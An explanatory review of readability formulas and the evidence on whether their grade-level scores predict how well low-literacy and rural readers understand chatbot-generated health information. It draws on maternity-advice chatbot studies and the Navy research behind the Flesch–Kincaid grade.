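# Do readability scores predict whether low-literacy and rural readers understand AI-generated health information?

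## What readability scores measure and how understanding is tested

A readability formula estimates a text's difficulty from countable features, chiefly the length of its words and sentences. Most formulas give the result as a grade level, the US school year whose pupils should be able to read the text. American educators devised the first ones in the 1920s to match schoolbooks to pupils. By the 1980s there were about 200, with users in journalism, insurance, the armed forces and health care, according to *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004), a history sympathetic to the formulas.

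Health researchers now apply the same readability equations to text from health chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text. Anyone can paste a chatbot's answer about back pain or pregnancy into a free online calculator and get a grade level. Researchers often use that grade to describe the chatbot as accessible or inaccessible to the public, but they are inferring whether people will understand the answer from its wording alone. They have done the least testing with the readers of most concern here, people who read poorly and people in rural areas.

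Researchers were inferring understanding from readability scores long before chatbots. In 2003 two public-health specialists, Mark Wegner and Deborah Girasek, scored 107 sets of instructions for installing child car seats and found an average reading level of grade 10. They compared this with a national literacy survey and concluded that the instructions were too hard for 80% of US adults. DuBay points out that they did not examine the instructions' design, completeness or organisation. They may well have been right that parents could not follow the instructions, but they based this on a count of long words.

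### Four formulas and what they count

The equations below use averages over a sample of text. Each formula has several published variants, and these are the standard ones.

| Formula | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word | Scale from about 0 (hard) to 100 (easy) |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | School grade |
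| SMOG | 3 + square root of the number of words with three or more syllables in 30 sentences | School grade |
| Dale–Chall score | 0.1579 × percentage of words missing from a list + 0.0496 × words per sentence + 3.6365 | Score that a table converts to a grade |

Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which researchers working for the US Navy derived from it, both use words per sentence and syllables per word but weight them differently. Long words matter more in Reading Ease and long sentences more in Flesch–Kincaid, according to UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019), a guide for designers. Based on the formulas' coefficients, an extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers a Reading Ease score as much as 8.3 extra words per sentence, but raises a Flesch–Kincaid grade only as much as 3 extra words per sentence.

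SMOG has no term for sentence length, but long sentences still raise the score. McLaughlin (1969) explained in *SMOG Grading* that when the number of sentences is fixed at 30, longer sentences add more words, and therefore more long words. He fitted the equation to 390 passages from a set of school reading tests, using for each passage the average reading grade of the pupils who had answered every question correctly. The standard error was about 1.5 grades, so for passages like these, a text that scores grade 8 has roughly a two-in-three chance of belonging between grades 6.5 and 9.5.

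Of the four scores, only Dale–Chall depends on which particular words a text uses. It counts a word as hard if it is not on a list of about 3,000 words that most American fourth-graders know. Formulas disagree about the same text partly because they define a "grade" differently. Dale and Chall aimed at a reader who can answer half the questions on a passage, while McLaughlin aimed at one who can answer all of them.

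A worked example shows what goes into the Flesch–Kincaid count. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient, "The stent is patent." A stent is a small tube that holds an artery open, and "patent" is medical jargon for unblocked. The sentence has four words and five syllables, or 1.25 syllables per word:

0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1.25 − 15.59 ≈ 0.7

A plain version might be "The small tube in your heart is still open." That has nine words and ten syllables, or about 1.11 per word:

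0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 1.11 − 15.59 ≈ 1.0

So the jargon scores as slightly easier. Reading Ease ranks the pair the other way, at about 97 for the jargon and 104 for the plain version. SMOG gives both the same score, since neither contains a three-syllable word. Dale–Chall separates them most clearly. With "stent" and "patent" both off its list, the jargon scores 11.7, a college-graduate level, while the plain version scores at most 5.8, even if "tube" is also off the list.

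This pair illustrates only which properties of a text the formulas count. The formulas suit longer samples, 100 words at a time for Dale–Chall and 30 sentences for SMOG, and a full page that contains short jargon will usually contain long jargon too.

The four scores do not measure word order or meaning. They stay the same if the words inside each sentence of a leaflet are shuffled, or if "take two tablets" becomes "take ten tablets". *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), warns writers that a grade does not show whether readers know the words or whether the sentences fit together. The Center for Health Care Strategies (CHCS) adds pictures and cultural fit to the omissions. Researchers knew most of this early on. In 1935 William Gray and Bernice Leary sorted 228 influences on readability into content,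 style, format and organisation, and judged content the most important by a slight margin. They based their formula on style because, according to DuBay, they could not measure the other three statistically.

Long words may not be hard in themselves. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, observed that most long, rare words in school English are compounds or derivatives that a reader can work out from the parts, such as "rustproof" or "helplessness". They conjectured that such words trouble mainly poor decoders, people who have difficulty breaking a word into usable pieces. They were writing about schoolchildren, so their conjecture needs checking before we apply it to adults. If it does hold for adults, syllable counts reflect something that matters more to weak readers than to everyone else, which is a point in favour of using the formulas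 for low-literacy readers.

Readability software miscounts unless someone first removes headings, bullet points and stray punctuation, as AHRQ advises, and chatbot answers often contain many of each. Syllable counts also suit English better than many other languages. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health considers grade-level tools inappropriate for many of those languages, especially ones in which readers pronounce every letter.

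### Ways of testing comprehension

Researchers use "comprehension" to mean what a reader can correctly answer, explain or do after reading. Every measure of comprehension also depends on some other skill, and people who read poorly are often weak in that skill too.

On a multiple-choice test, a weak reader has to read the questions and answer options as well as the passage, so a wrong answer may mean that the reader misunderstood the question. Readers can also answer correctly without understanding the passage. Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right and half of true-or-false ones, and a person who has lived with a disease for years may answer from memory. McLaughlin distrusted scores such as "75% correct" because they depend so heavily on which questions the tester picked. Reading the questions aloud helps, though the listener then has to hold all the options in mind.

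In a cloze test, readers fill in missing words instead of answering questions. The tester deletes words at regular intervals, usually every fifth. Under strict scoring, only the exact original word counts, so even advanced readers rarely get above 65%. According to DuBay, 50 to 60% is enough for reading without help. Gemoets, Rosemblat and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing Readability of Consumer Health Information*, gave cloze passages from 20 health texts to 40 people recruited at the US National Library of Medicine, mostly professionals but no medical experts. Mean scores ranged from 57.4% on health columns and fact sheets for patients to 39.5% on home guides. If these readers could restore only two words in five in the home guides, weak readers may restore almost none, and a test on which everyone scores near zero cannot show which of two texts is better. DuBay describes cloze as suitable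 for intermediate and advanced readers. Another weakness is that readers can often fill in a missing "of" or "the" from grammar alone.

In a free recall test, people report everything they remember. McLaughlin used this method to check SMOG, avoiding questions because they give hints. He had 64 university students each read and retell eight 1,000-word magazine passages, then scored each retelling against ten main ideas that three literacy specialists had chosen beforehand. The more long words a passage had, the fewer ideas students recalled per minute of reading, with no exceptions among the eight passages. However, recall rewards good memory and fluent speech, and university students are strong in both.

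In teach-back, a health worker asks people to explain in their own words, or show, what they have been told. They don't have to answer written questions, but the result depends partly on how well they can put things into words. The law professor Robert Benson raised this objection to a well-known study of jury instructions, in which Robert and Veda Charrow played recorded instructions to people called for jury duty in Maryland and asked for a paraphrase. The paraphrases captured 45% of the original instructions and 59% of the rewritten ones. Benson put three of the rewritten instructions on paper, tested law students and non-lawyers with cloze, and found almost full understanding. The comparison is loose because he changed the people and the medium as well as the test, but the same wording appeared much better understood in his study.

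Demonstration, where a person counts out the tablets or fills in the form, is the test that most resembles what a patient must do at home. It works only for texts that call for an action, and a person may perform a familiar action correctly without understanding the text.

Whether readers can see the text while answering questions also matters. Thomas Duffy and Paula Kabance rewrote passages from a grade 11 to a grade 5 reading level and tested them on 1,169 Navy trainees under four conditions. Scores improved significantly in only one condition, in which trainees answered multiple-choice questions from memory, and only among weaker readers given the version with simpler vocabulary. DuBay blames the poor results on choppy rewriting, which may be right but does not explain why the same passages showed a benefit on one test and none on the other three.

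Perceived ease differs from all of these. In *The Readability Study*, an Australian trial, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) asked readers to rate on seven-point scales how easy and how straightforward a text was, and measured knowledge separately with 14 questions. Both measures are needed because someone may misread an instruction without noticing and still find it easy. Ratings can help researchers judge, for example, whether people are likely to give up on a page, but they cannot replace a comprehension score.

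### Health literacy, reading skill and how many people lack them

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Mac and colleagues define it more broadly to include the organisations whose structures and resources make this possible. Health literacy depends partly on general reading skill, but knowledge of the subject also matters. A poor reader who has managed her diabetes for twenty years may understand a page about insulin that confuses a good reader who is unfamiliar with the disease. In an experiment on prior knowledge, Eileen Entin and George Klare tested 66 psychology students on encyclopedia passages at two levels of difficulty. The easier versions helped most when the students knew and cared least about the topic.

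Researchers measure health literacy mainly by self-report or by performance test, and Mac and colleagues used one of each. The self-report measure is one question about how confident people feel filling out medical forms by themselves, with five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". Anyone who answers "somewhat" or lower counts as having inadequate health literacy. In the performance test, people see a label for an invented medicine and answer four questions about it, such as how many days they may take it at most. Anyone who gets more than one wrong counts as having low health literacy.

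The same 2,235 Australian adults took both tests. The self-report item classed 9.4% of them as having inadequate health literacy, while the medicine-label test classed 28.2% as low. "Limited health literacy" therefore has no fixed meaning across studies. It means scoring below the cut-off of a particular test, and a finding about people with limited health literacy is hard to interpret unless the test is named. These participants also came from an online survey panel, which people who struggle badly with text rarely join.

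The best recent figures on general reading skill come from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), a survey that tests adults directly on tasks. It is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and reports results in levels from below 1 up to 5. In the 2023 round, one in four adults across the OECD scored at Level 1 or below in literacy (Meierkord, 2025, *Unequal Skills, Unequal Lives*). The US figure was 28%, up from 19% in 2017 (National Center for Education Statistics, 2024, *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills*). The average US score was 258, close to the international average of 260.

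OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults across the OECD, and 37% in the United States, score at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy. These adults typically have trouble finding one explicitly stated fact in a short text, following simple instructions or completing a basic form. Many of them could struggle with a page of health advice at any grade level.

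The trend is harder to interpret because the 2023 round included people whom earlier rounds had left out for not speaking the survey's language, and because it measured very weak readers more precisely. The OECD advises caution when comparing results over time for groups with many very weak readers, although its own analysis, which leaves out the newly included people, still shows a significant rise in low skills in the United States over the decade. The survey covers only ages 16 to 65 (Keiper and Rampey, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 U.S. PIAAC Results*), so it misses the older people who use health care most. None of these headline figures separates rural from urban residents.

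PIAAC does not test health literacy, but a 2003 US survey did. NCES's *Health Literacy* describes it as the first large national survey of its kind and a baseline for later ones. Its definition of health literacy was narrower than Mac and colleagues', covering only reading and understanding written health information. Participants worked through 28 health tasks with materials such as pamphlets and prescription labels (Patient Care Online, *Health Information Goes Over Heads of Many US Adults*). Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues (2006), in *The Health Literacy of America's Adults*, placed 14% of adults in the lowest category, Below Basic, 22% in Basic, 53% in Intermediate and about 12% in Proficient. The percentages are dated, but it is still relevant that adults in the two lowest categories were less likely than others to get health information from written sources, including the internet,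 and more likely to get a lot of it from radio and television.

### Where the advice to write at grade 5 to 8 comes from

Health bodies have turned figures like these into targets, and Mac and colleagues list several. AHRQ recommends grade 5 to 6 or below for adults with low health literacy, although its own tip sheet says a grade alone is a poor way to judge a document. The UK's National Health Service recommends a level between grades 6 and 9, and two Australian state health departments recommend grade 8. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health says grade 8 or lower is a common goal for general audiences. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Readability* prefers grade 4 to 6 for critical information such as medication instructions. Papers disagree on what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends. *Examining the Reading Level of Internet Medical Information* gives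 the NIH recommendation as grade 6 to 7, while other medical papers give it as grade 6 or grade 8.

The grade-level thresholds appear to be based on the fact that the average American adult reads at about grade 7 or 8 and many read well below that, so a text for everyone should be written a little lower. AHRQ offers a similar rule of thumb that people usually read three to five years below the last grade they completed. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that readers and texts are graded on the same scale, and that a reader at grade 6 will understand a text that scores grade 6. Mac and colleagues found neither a transparent rationale for the thresholds nor clear evidence for choosing one over another.

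Some direct evidence supports writing at a low grade level. *Patient Education Materials*, a journal article, cites a trial in which Overland and colleagues gave 85 patients with diabetes dietary information at one of three levels. At grade 6, 60% understood it without help, compared with 21% at grade 9 and 19% at grade 11. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to grade level, because people who rewrite a text for weaker readers usually improve more than its word and sentence lengths. Mac and colleagues make this criticism of most earlier studies. The nearly identical results at grades 9 and 11 also count against the idea that understanding improves with each lower grade.

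Rewriting a text to meet a grade 6 or 8 target also takes time, and may break the connections between ideas or leave out key messages. Part 7 of the *Toolkit for Making Written Material Clear and Effective*, from CMS, the agency that runs the US Medicare programme, lists the potential for harm among its four reasons for caution about readability formulas. The toolkit ceased to be official guidance in March 2024.

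### Three meanings of "predict"

Supporters of readability formulas call them predictive, and critics deny it. Part of the disagreement comes from the word, which covers three different claims.

One claim is that readability formulas can rank texts by difficulty, so that readers as a group do worse on texts with higher grades. This claim has a good deal of support. In the study by Gemoets and colleagues, the average grade from five formulas correlated at −0.581 with cloze scores across the 20 health texts. The grade therefore accounted for about a third of the variation between texts, which is useful but leaves most of it unexplained. Correlations also depend on how widely the texts vary in difficulty. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated a validation study using only seventh-graders and texts suited to them, text features accounted for 20 to 40% of the variation in pupils' results, against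 80 to 85% in the original, as Anderson and Davison report. The formulas are therefore likely to be less useful for comparing two chatbot answers to the same question, which probably differ much less in difficulty than a primer and a physics textbook.

The claim that a score can match a text to a reader is stronger, and a nurse relies on it when she hands a grade 6 leaflet to a patient who reads at grade 6. Anderson and Davison's main objection is that the developers of formulas had averaged results over whole school grades, which removes the differences between individuals before the analysis starts. A class that reads at grade 4 on average may range from grade 2 to grade 6, so a grade 4 text will be too hard for some pupils and too easy for others. Anderson and Davison said they would not be surprised if the best formulas explained 10% of the variation in individual scores. That figure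 was a guess, and they made clear that nobody had yet done the analysis.

The remaining claim is that if an editor or an LLM rewrites a text from grade 12 to grade 6, more people will understand it. Even a strong correlation between scores and comprehension would not establish this, because texts on hard subjects tend to use long words, and replacing the words leaves the subject as hard as before. In 1976 George Klare, the leading reviewer of readability research, examined 36 experiments on rewriting. Comprehension or retention improved in 19 of them, results were mixed in 6, and there was no measurable effect in 11. DuBay finds this encouraging and notes that an experiment with a null result may simply have missed a real gain. Klare attributed the successes to researchers having changed the underlying causes of difficulty, "probably with considerable effort", while they lowered the score.

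## Chatbot maternity advice for Indian women, judged by readability scores

Many women in India hesitate to talk to a doctor about pregnancy because of stigma or privacy concerns, and some now ask a chatbot instead. Vissamsetty, Bhanusree and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy*, examined the answers these women might get by putting 17 questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Google Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. The questions covered early pregnancy through the period after birth and included myths common in India. The researchers told each chatbot to answer as an experienced local expert in maternity care, and they collected doctors' answers for comparison. They scored the chatbots' answers with six readability formulas, but no pregnant women or mothers read the answers.

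| Average score | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 64.63 | 58.11 | 53.89 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 7.53 | 8.24 | 9.67 |
| Automated Readability Index | 8.30 | 8.54 | 10.06 |
| Gunning Fog | 9.86 | 10.59 | 12.35 |
| SMOG | 10.04 | 10.83 | 12.00 |
| Dale–Chall score | 9.19 | 9.47 | 10.10 |

The Automated Readability Index (ARI) and Gunning Fog both express reading difficulty as a school grade. Both use sentence length, which ARI combines with characters per word and Gunning Fog combines with the share of words that have three or more syllables.

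ChatGPT's answers have the simplest wording on all six formulas, followed by Gemini's and then Perplexity's. The researchers published only averages, so it is hard to tell whether the small gap between ChatGPT and Gemini would remain with a different set of 17 questions.

The formulas give very different grade levels for the same answers. ChatGPT's answers have a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 7.53, which is middle-school level, and Vissamsetty and colleagues describe them that way. The same answers are at grade 10 on SMOG, and their Dale–Chall score of 9.19 converts to grades 13 to 15, or college level. Vissamsetty and colleagues say that a Dale–Chall score below 5.0, which corresponds to grade 4 or lower, suggests high accessibility, but they do not comment on ChatGPT missing that threshold by more than four points. A clinic that wanted grade 8 leaflets could accept ChatGPT's answers based on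 Flesch–Kincaid or reject them based on SMOG or Dale–Chall.

### Why one text gets several grades

Part of the explanation is that the formulas are based on different levels of comprehension. SMOG is based on readers answering every question correctly. Flesch Reading Ease is based on a score of 75% on a multiple-choice test, and Flesch–Kincaid on 35% on a cloze (fill-in-the-blank) test, according to *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information*. Even good readers get low cloze scores, but 35% is still well below the score DuBay sets for reading without help.

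SMOG should therefore give higher grades than Flesch–Kincaid, and it usually does. In *Computerized versus hand-scored health literacy tools*, researchers scored 148 printed documents for patients and got an average grade of 9.6 on SMOG and 6.5 on Flesch–Kincaid. Most of the documents came from a company that promised a maximum of grade 8 for its standard range. All 115 standard documents scored above that limit on SMOG, but only 12 did on Flesch–Kincaid.

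AI-generated text shows a similar gap. In *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery*, Major, Shah and colleagues (2026) scored 982 summaries that an AI scribe had written from recordings of appointments at a US clinic. The summaries averaged 9.3 on Flesch–Kincaid and 12.4 on SMOG. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, the figures for AI explanations were 7.6 and 10.2. The 2.5-grade gap between ChatGPT's two scores in the maternity study is therefore not unusual.

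Dale–Chall does not fit this explanation. Dale and Chall had in mind a reader who gets half the questions right, so their formula ought to give a lower grade than SMOG, and for ChatGPT's answers it gives a much higher one. The difference probably comes from what the formula counts. The two Flesch equations use the same two inputs, so we can work back from ChatGPT's average scores to its average wording, which comes to about 13.2 words per sentence and 1.52 syllables per word. Putting that sentence length into the Dale–Chall equation gives the percentage of words missing from the list of familiar words:

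(9.19 − 3.6365 − 0.0496 × 13.2) ÷ 0.1579 ≈ 31

ChatGPT wrote fairly short sentences with fairly short words, but nearly a third of those words were not on the Dale–Chall list of familiar words. To score at grade 7 or 8 on the Dale–Chall formula with sentences of the same length, it would have had to roughly halve that share.

The 31% figure is high and may be partly an artefact. The rules for using the Dale–Chall list treat regular plurals and common verb endings as familiar, so software that ignores those rules will count too many hard words. The list is also based on the words American fourth-graders knew. A pregnant woman in India may know "trimester" but not an everyday American word.

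A page's readability score also depends on which calculator is used. Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, ran ten web pages on subjects such as diabetes and COVID-19 through eight calculators. Scores for the same page on the same formula differed by up to 12.9 grades. Most of the differences shrank when the researchers first cleaned the text, for example by removing incomplete sentences and full stops in the middle of sentences. For half the pages, however, cleaning removed more than a fifth of the text.

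Mac and colleagues also calculated the scores by hand and compared them with the calculators' results. Microsoft Word did well on Flesch–Kincaid, and two programs did well on SMOG, one of them from the researchers' own laboratory. The researchers rated everything else as poor. On ARI, the free calculator WebFX could score uncleaned text anywhere from about 7 grades too low to 6 grades too high. Vissamsetty and colleagues do not name the calculator they used or mention cleaning the text, so we cannot tell whether their figure of 7.53 is accurate even to the nearest grade.

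### From a score to "accessible"

The abstract of the maternity study presents ChatGPT and Perplexity as promising tools for "improving digital health literacy in underserved Indian communities". A readability score can support that claim only if many other assumptions hold.

| What has to be true | What the researchers did about it |
|---|---|
| The wording is simple | Tested it with six formulas, which disagree about the level |
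| The answer is correct | Tested it indirectly, by measuring similarity to doctors' answers |
| The woman can get to a chatbot | Cited national figures on internet use |
| She reads the language of the answer | Did not test it |
| She reads well enough to follow the answer | Did not test it |
| She has the background knowledge the answer assumes | Did not test it |
| She trusts the answer enough to act on it | Did not test it |

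The researchers note that India has over 830 million internet users and that nearly half of rural women are now online. More than half of rural women are therefore still offline and are surely among the underserved.

Language may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers used English formulas, and a grade for English text cannot be used to predict what a woman will understand if she reads only Telugu or Hindi, or does not read at all. Even for women who read English, the grades refer to American schools. A woman who had eight years of schooling in another language, with English as one subject among several, is unlikely to read English as well as the American eighth grader the formula assumes.

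Background knowledge and trust matter especially for the questions about myths. If a woman's relatives have told her that a certain food will harm the baby, she may understand an answer that contradicts them and still not believe it, or she may misread it as agreeing with what she already thinks. The paper's title begins with "Trust", but the researchers did not measure trust in the chatbots.

The paper also compares the content of the chatbots' answers with that of the doctors' answers, but the results are weaker than the write-up implies. Cosine similarity measures how closely two texts match in meaning, from 0 for no match to 1 for a close match. Perplexity had the highest average, at 0.206. Another measure compares the nouns in the two texts, and ChatGPT's overlap with the doctors was between 0.172 and 0.216, also out of 1. These low scores do not show that the chatbots were wrong, because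 a doctor's two-line reply and a chatbot's full page can give the same advice in different words. However, they are also poor evidence for the paper's statement that ChatGPT's answers were accurate.

The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract, which treats the reading levels as grounds for hope. In the conclusion, the researchers write that these levels "may hinder comprehension among women from diverse backgrounds" in rural and semi-urban areas, and they call for real-world validation. Either view could be right, and nobody can tell which without having some women read the answers.

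### How common this kind of study is

The maternity study is a small example of a very common design. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (Olszewski, Brzeziński and colleagues, 2026) found 140 studies, all published between 2023 and 2025, that had applied readability formulas to chatbots' medical answers. Researchers used Flesch–Kincaid 117 times, SMOG 39 times, and Dale–Chall, on which ChatGPT scored very poorly in the maternity study, only 3 times. Sixty of the studies came from the United States, 34 from Turkey and 6 from India.

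Ugas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 studies on using AI to rewrite health information in plain language. Ayre, Shao and Dunn (2026) report in *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center* that the review's main finding was that AI tools can improve readability scores substantially but often miss the target grade level. They add that people who write prompts for plain-language health advice mostly judge success by readability scores, and that few studies include patients' perspectives.

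*Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of 31 studies, which means it maps what researchers have done without grading the quality of each study. All 31 studies used at least one readability formula, and none tested whether lay people understood the simplified text. Krenn and colleagues limited the review to patient education materials partway through, so this finding does not extend to discharge letters or clinical notes, which a few trials have tested with readers.

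Four of the 31 studies used both readability scores and experts' judgements of whether the text was understandable. Scores improved in almost every analysis, but experts judged the text understandable in only 5 of 16, a total added up from the results Krenn and colleagues report. This suggests that a better score may not mean better understanding. The evidence is thin, however, and Krenn and colleagues point out that experts are not reliable judges of what lay people understand. They also note that formulas may rate short jargon as easy, giving the example of "HbA1c", for which the plainer wording is "long-term blood sugar".

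### What grade levels chatbots usually get

Most published averages are above the recommended grade 6 or 8, but they vary widely. The table below adds three recent studies to the maternity results, on ear tubes for children (*Large language models for tympanostomy patient education*), chronic kidney disease (*Guidelines vs. generative AI in CKD patient education*) and depression around childbirth (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Can large language models be trusted?*).

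| Subject | Formula | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Flesch–Kincaid | ChatGPT-4o 7.5, Gemini 8.2, Perplexity 9.7 |
| Ear tubes, long answers | Flesch–Kincaid | ChatGPT-4o 9.0, Google Search AI 9.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.8 |
| Kidney disease | Flesch–Kincaid | Gemini 9.6, ChatGPT-4o mini 11.3 |
| Perinatal depression | ARI | Copilot 13.5, DeepSeek 13.9, ChatGPT-5 14.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.1, Grok 4 15.8 |

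In the kidney study, a guideline written by people scored 9.4, about the same as Gemini, so high reading grades are not unique to chatbots.

The maternity study and the depression study overlap in subject and both used ARI, but ChatGPT scored 8.3 in one and 14.0 in the other. The two teams used different versions of ChatGPT, different questions and possibly different calculators. Huang and colleagues entered each question without further instructions, while Vissamsetty and colleagues told the chatbots to answer as an expert. Because of these differences, the scores don't show that ChatGPT's answers became about six grades harder to read between versions.

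Instructions alone can change readability scores a lot. In *AI-generated explanations in kidney transplantation*, the average Flesch Reading Ease score rose from 23.6 to 62.4 after the researchers asked for text at grade 8 or below. Even describing the reader can change the scores. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two models explain a diagnosis to an imaginary patient and varied the patient's education. Claude 3.7 wrote at about grade 6.8 on Flesch–Kincaid for someone with a high-school diploma or less, and at 12.1 for someone with a medical degree. GPT-4o went from 8.3 to 11.2. Vissamsetty and colleagues described the expert to their chatbots but not the women who would read the answers. Adding a sentence about the women might have changed the scores more than switching chatbots did.

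Averages across many studies are no more reliable. Olszewski and colleagues give an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 13.9 for ChatGPT-4, 13.1 for Gemini and 19.6 for Perplexity. The standard deviations are about 8 grades for ChatGPT-4 and Gemini and 13.5 for Perplexity, too large for the averages to mean much. Oddly, the Flesch–Kincaid grade is also higher than the SMOG grade for all three chatbots, when it is normally lower. This may be partly because different studies contributed to each average. Bullet points are another plausible cause. If a calculator counts a long bulleted list as a single sentence, the average sentence length rises sharply, and every ten extra words per sentence add 3.9 to a Flesch–Kincaid grade. SMOG rises more slowly because it uses a square root.

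Olszewski and colleagues also name two DeepSeek models as the most accessible, but they had only one or two studies of each. In Huang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's text was about as hard to read as ChatGPT's.

Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem, at least as the formulas measure it. *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education*, from July 2026, still describes "persistent readability challenges". The study used WebFX, the calculator that did badly in Mac and colleagues' comparison, but also recalculated every score by hand, which more researchers should do.

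### The case for scoring anyway

Readability formulas are popular because they are fast and inexpensive, and they are sometimes the only practical option. BMJ Group's *They are largely college level readability, which isn't recommended for patient content* describes an analysis of 4.6 million letters that a UK hospital trust's eye clinics sent to about 805,000 patients between 2013 and 2025. The average Flesch Reading Ease score was 51.1, and 95% of the letters were harder to read than recommended. Letters from children's services and optometry were among the easiest, possibly because the writers address parents or use templates. No one could run a comprehension test on millions of letters, but a hospital could use these scores to decide which clinics to look at first. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure which aspects of the letters mattered most to patients.

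Scores are also repeatable. The same software always gives the same text the same score, while a panel of human raters may not. An LLM's answers vary between runs, but their average scores can be stable. In the study of AI explanations of medical notes, the researchers generated each explanation three times and got average Flesch–Kincaid grades of 7.60, 7.69 and 7.54. Individual explanations varied more, typically by a little under one grade.

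The formulas mostly agree about which texts are harder. Major and colleagues compared five formulas on their 982 visit summaries and found an agreement of 0.882, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is some support for using a formula to rank texts, the weakest of the three meanings of "predict", although the formulas count such similar things that they could easily all be wrong together. It doesn't support using a cut-off, because the share of summaries that pass depends on the formula. By Flesch–Kincaid, 14.2% of the summaries met the grade 8 standard, but hardly any can have met it by SMOG, since the easiest summary scored 7.7.

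One readability formula and one carefully checked calculator are probably enough for a developer to tell whether a new prompt has made a chatbot's wording simpler. SMOG has some advantages for this purpose because its scores vary less between samples of the same text and depend less on formatting, according to *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*, a trial of software for health writers.

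Most of the researchers who use readability formulas know the formulas' limits. Yao and colleagues write that readability scores cannot be equated with comprehension. Ayre and colleagues call readability "a narrow construct". Olszewski and colleagues want randomised trials of what people understand, remember and decide after reading chatbots' answers. Major and colleagues also want tests with patients.

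These warnings tend not to affect the conclusions. Yao and colleagues report their scores as "understandability" and conclude that the models' explanations may be too complex for patients in general. Olszewski and colleagues conclude that most chatbot output is too complex for typical patients, though none of the scores they collected came from a patient. Both conclusions may well be true, but like the more hopeful claims in the maternity study, they rely on the untested assumption that readability scores predict what readers understand.

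Krenn and colleagues recommend testing simplified texts on lay people with different levels of health literacy, using multiple-choice questions or cloze tests. This would not have been a huge undertaking for the maternity study, which had only 17 questions. Testing a few dozen women at an antenatal clinic could have shown whether they understood the answers.

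## The Navy studies behind the Flesch–Kincaid grade

The formula researchers most often apply to chatbots' medical answers began as a tool for US Navy training manuals. In the early 1970s, Navy enlisted personnel read at about grade 9 or 10 on average, and most of their study material was harder than that. An Air Force study had already found that hard-to-read instructions led to costly mistakes. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) therefore recalculated three existing formulas to suit Navy readers. Their new version of Flesch Reading Ease became the Flesch–Kincaid grade.

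### From sailors' test scores to an equation

The researchers took 23 passages from the manuals that sailors studied for their jobs, then dropped five that proved too easy or too hard for a class of 30 psychology students. The remaining 18 averaged 170 words, and their topics included patching a leaking pipe, washing clothes in sea water and knowing when to salute. None covered electronics because most electronics manuals were secret.

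In the autumn of 1974, the researchers tested 569 people at four technical schools on two Navy bases and kept the results of 531. Most were recent high school graduates with less than six months in the Navy, and nearly all were men. Their average score on the Navy's general classification test was 54.7, close to the average of 54.3 for all enlisted personnel.

Each person first took the comprehension part of a standard reading test, which gave them a reading grade. Each then took a cloze test on nine of the 18 passages, filling in every fifth word. The scorers accepted only the exact missing word but allowed minor misspellings.

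The researchers then gave each passage a grade. Following an earlier Army study, they used the reading grade at which half the sailors scored 35% or better. They chose 35% because other researchers had found that a cloze score of 35 to 40% was comparable to 75% on a multiple-choice test. The passage grades ran from 5.5, for a text on the role of the Navyman, to 16.3, for one on air currents.

The last step was multiple regression, a statistical method that here found the weights for words per sentence and syllables per word that best matched the grades of the 18 passages. Online calculators still use the resulting equation: grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

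A Flesch–Kincaid grade of 8 is therefore an estimate that half the sailors who read at grade 8 would restore at least 35% of the missing words. Even if the estimate were perfect, the other half would restore fewer.

It was not perfect. Kincaid and colleagues published both the grade that each passage earned from the sailors' scores and the grade that the new formula gave it. Here are six of the 18:

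| Passage | Grade from sailors' scores | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the Navyman | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| When to salute | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Personal appearance of petty officers | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Uniforms of the day | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Rope construction | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Preheating for welding | 16.1 | 16.7 |

Across all 18 passages, the two grades differ by an average of 2.1 levels, and for nine passages they differ by more than 2.5. Their correlation is about 0.75, so the formula accounts for a little over half of the variation in difficulty. That is respectable for ranking texts, but the researchers fitted the equation to these same passages, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

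### Which readers and texts the grade describes

Kincaid and colleagues wrote that the new formulas were "specifically for Navy use", and some features of the data make it risky to ignore this restriction.

On the same passages, the new formulas gave scores about 1 to 1.5 grades lower than the old ones. The researchers thought this was because sailors already knew the vocabulary of Navy documents and much of the content. If so, the formula's lower grades reflect that familiarity. A newly diagnosed patient reading about her disease may not know the subject that well, so the formula could make the text look easier than it is for her.

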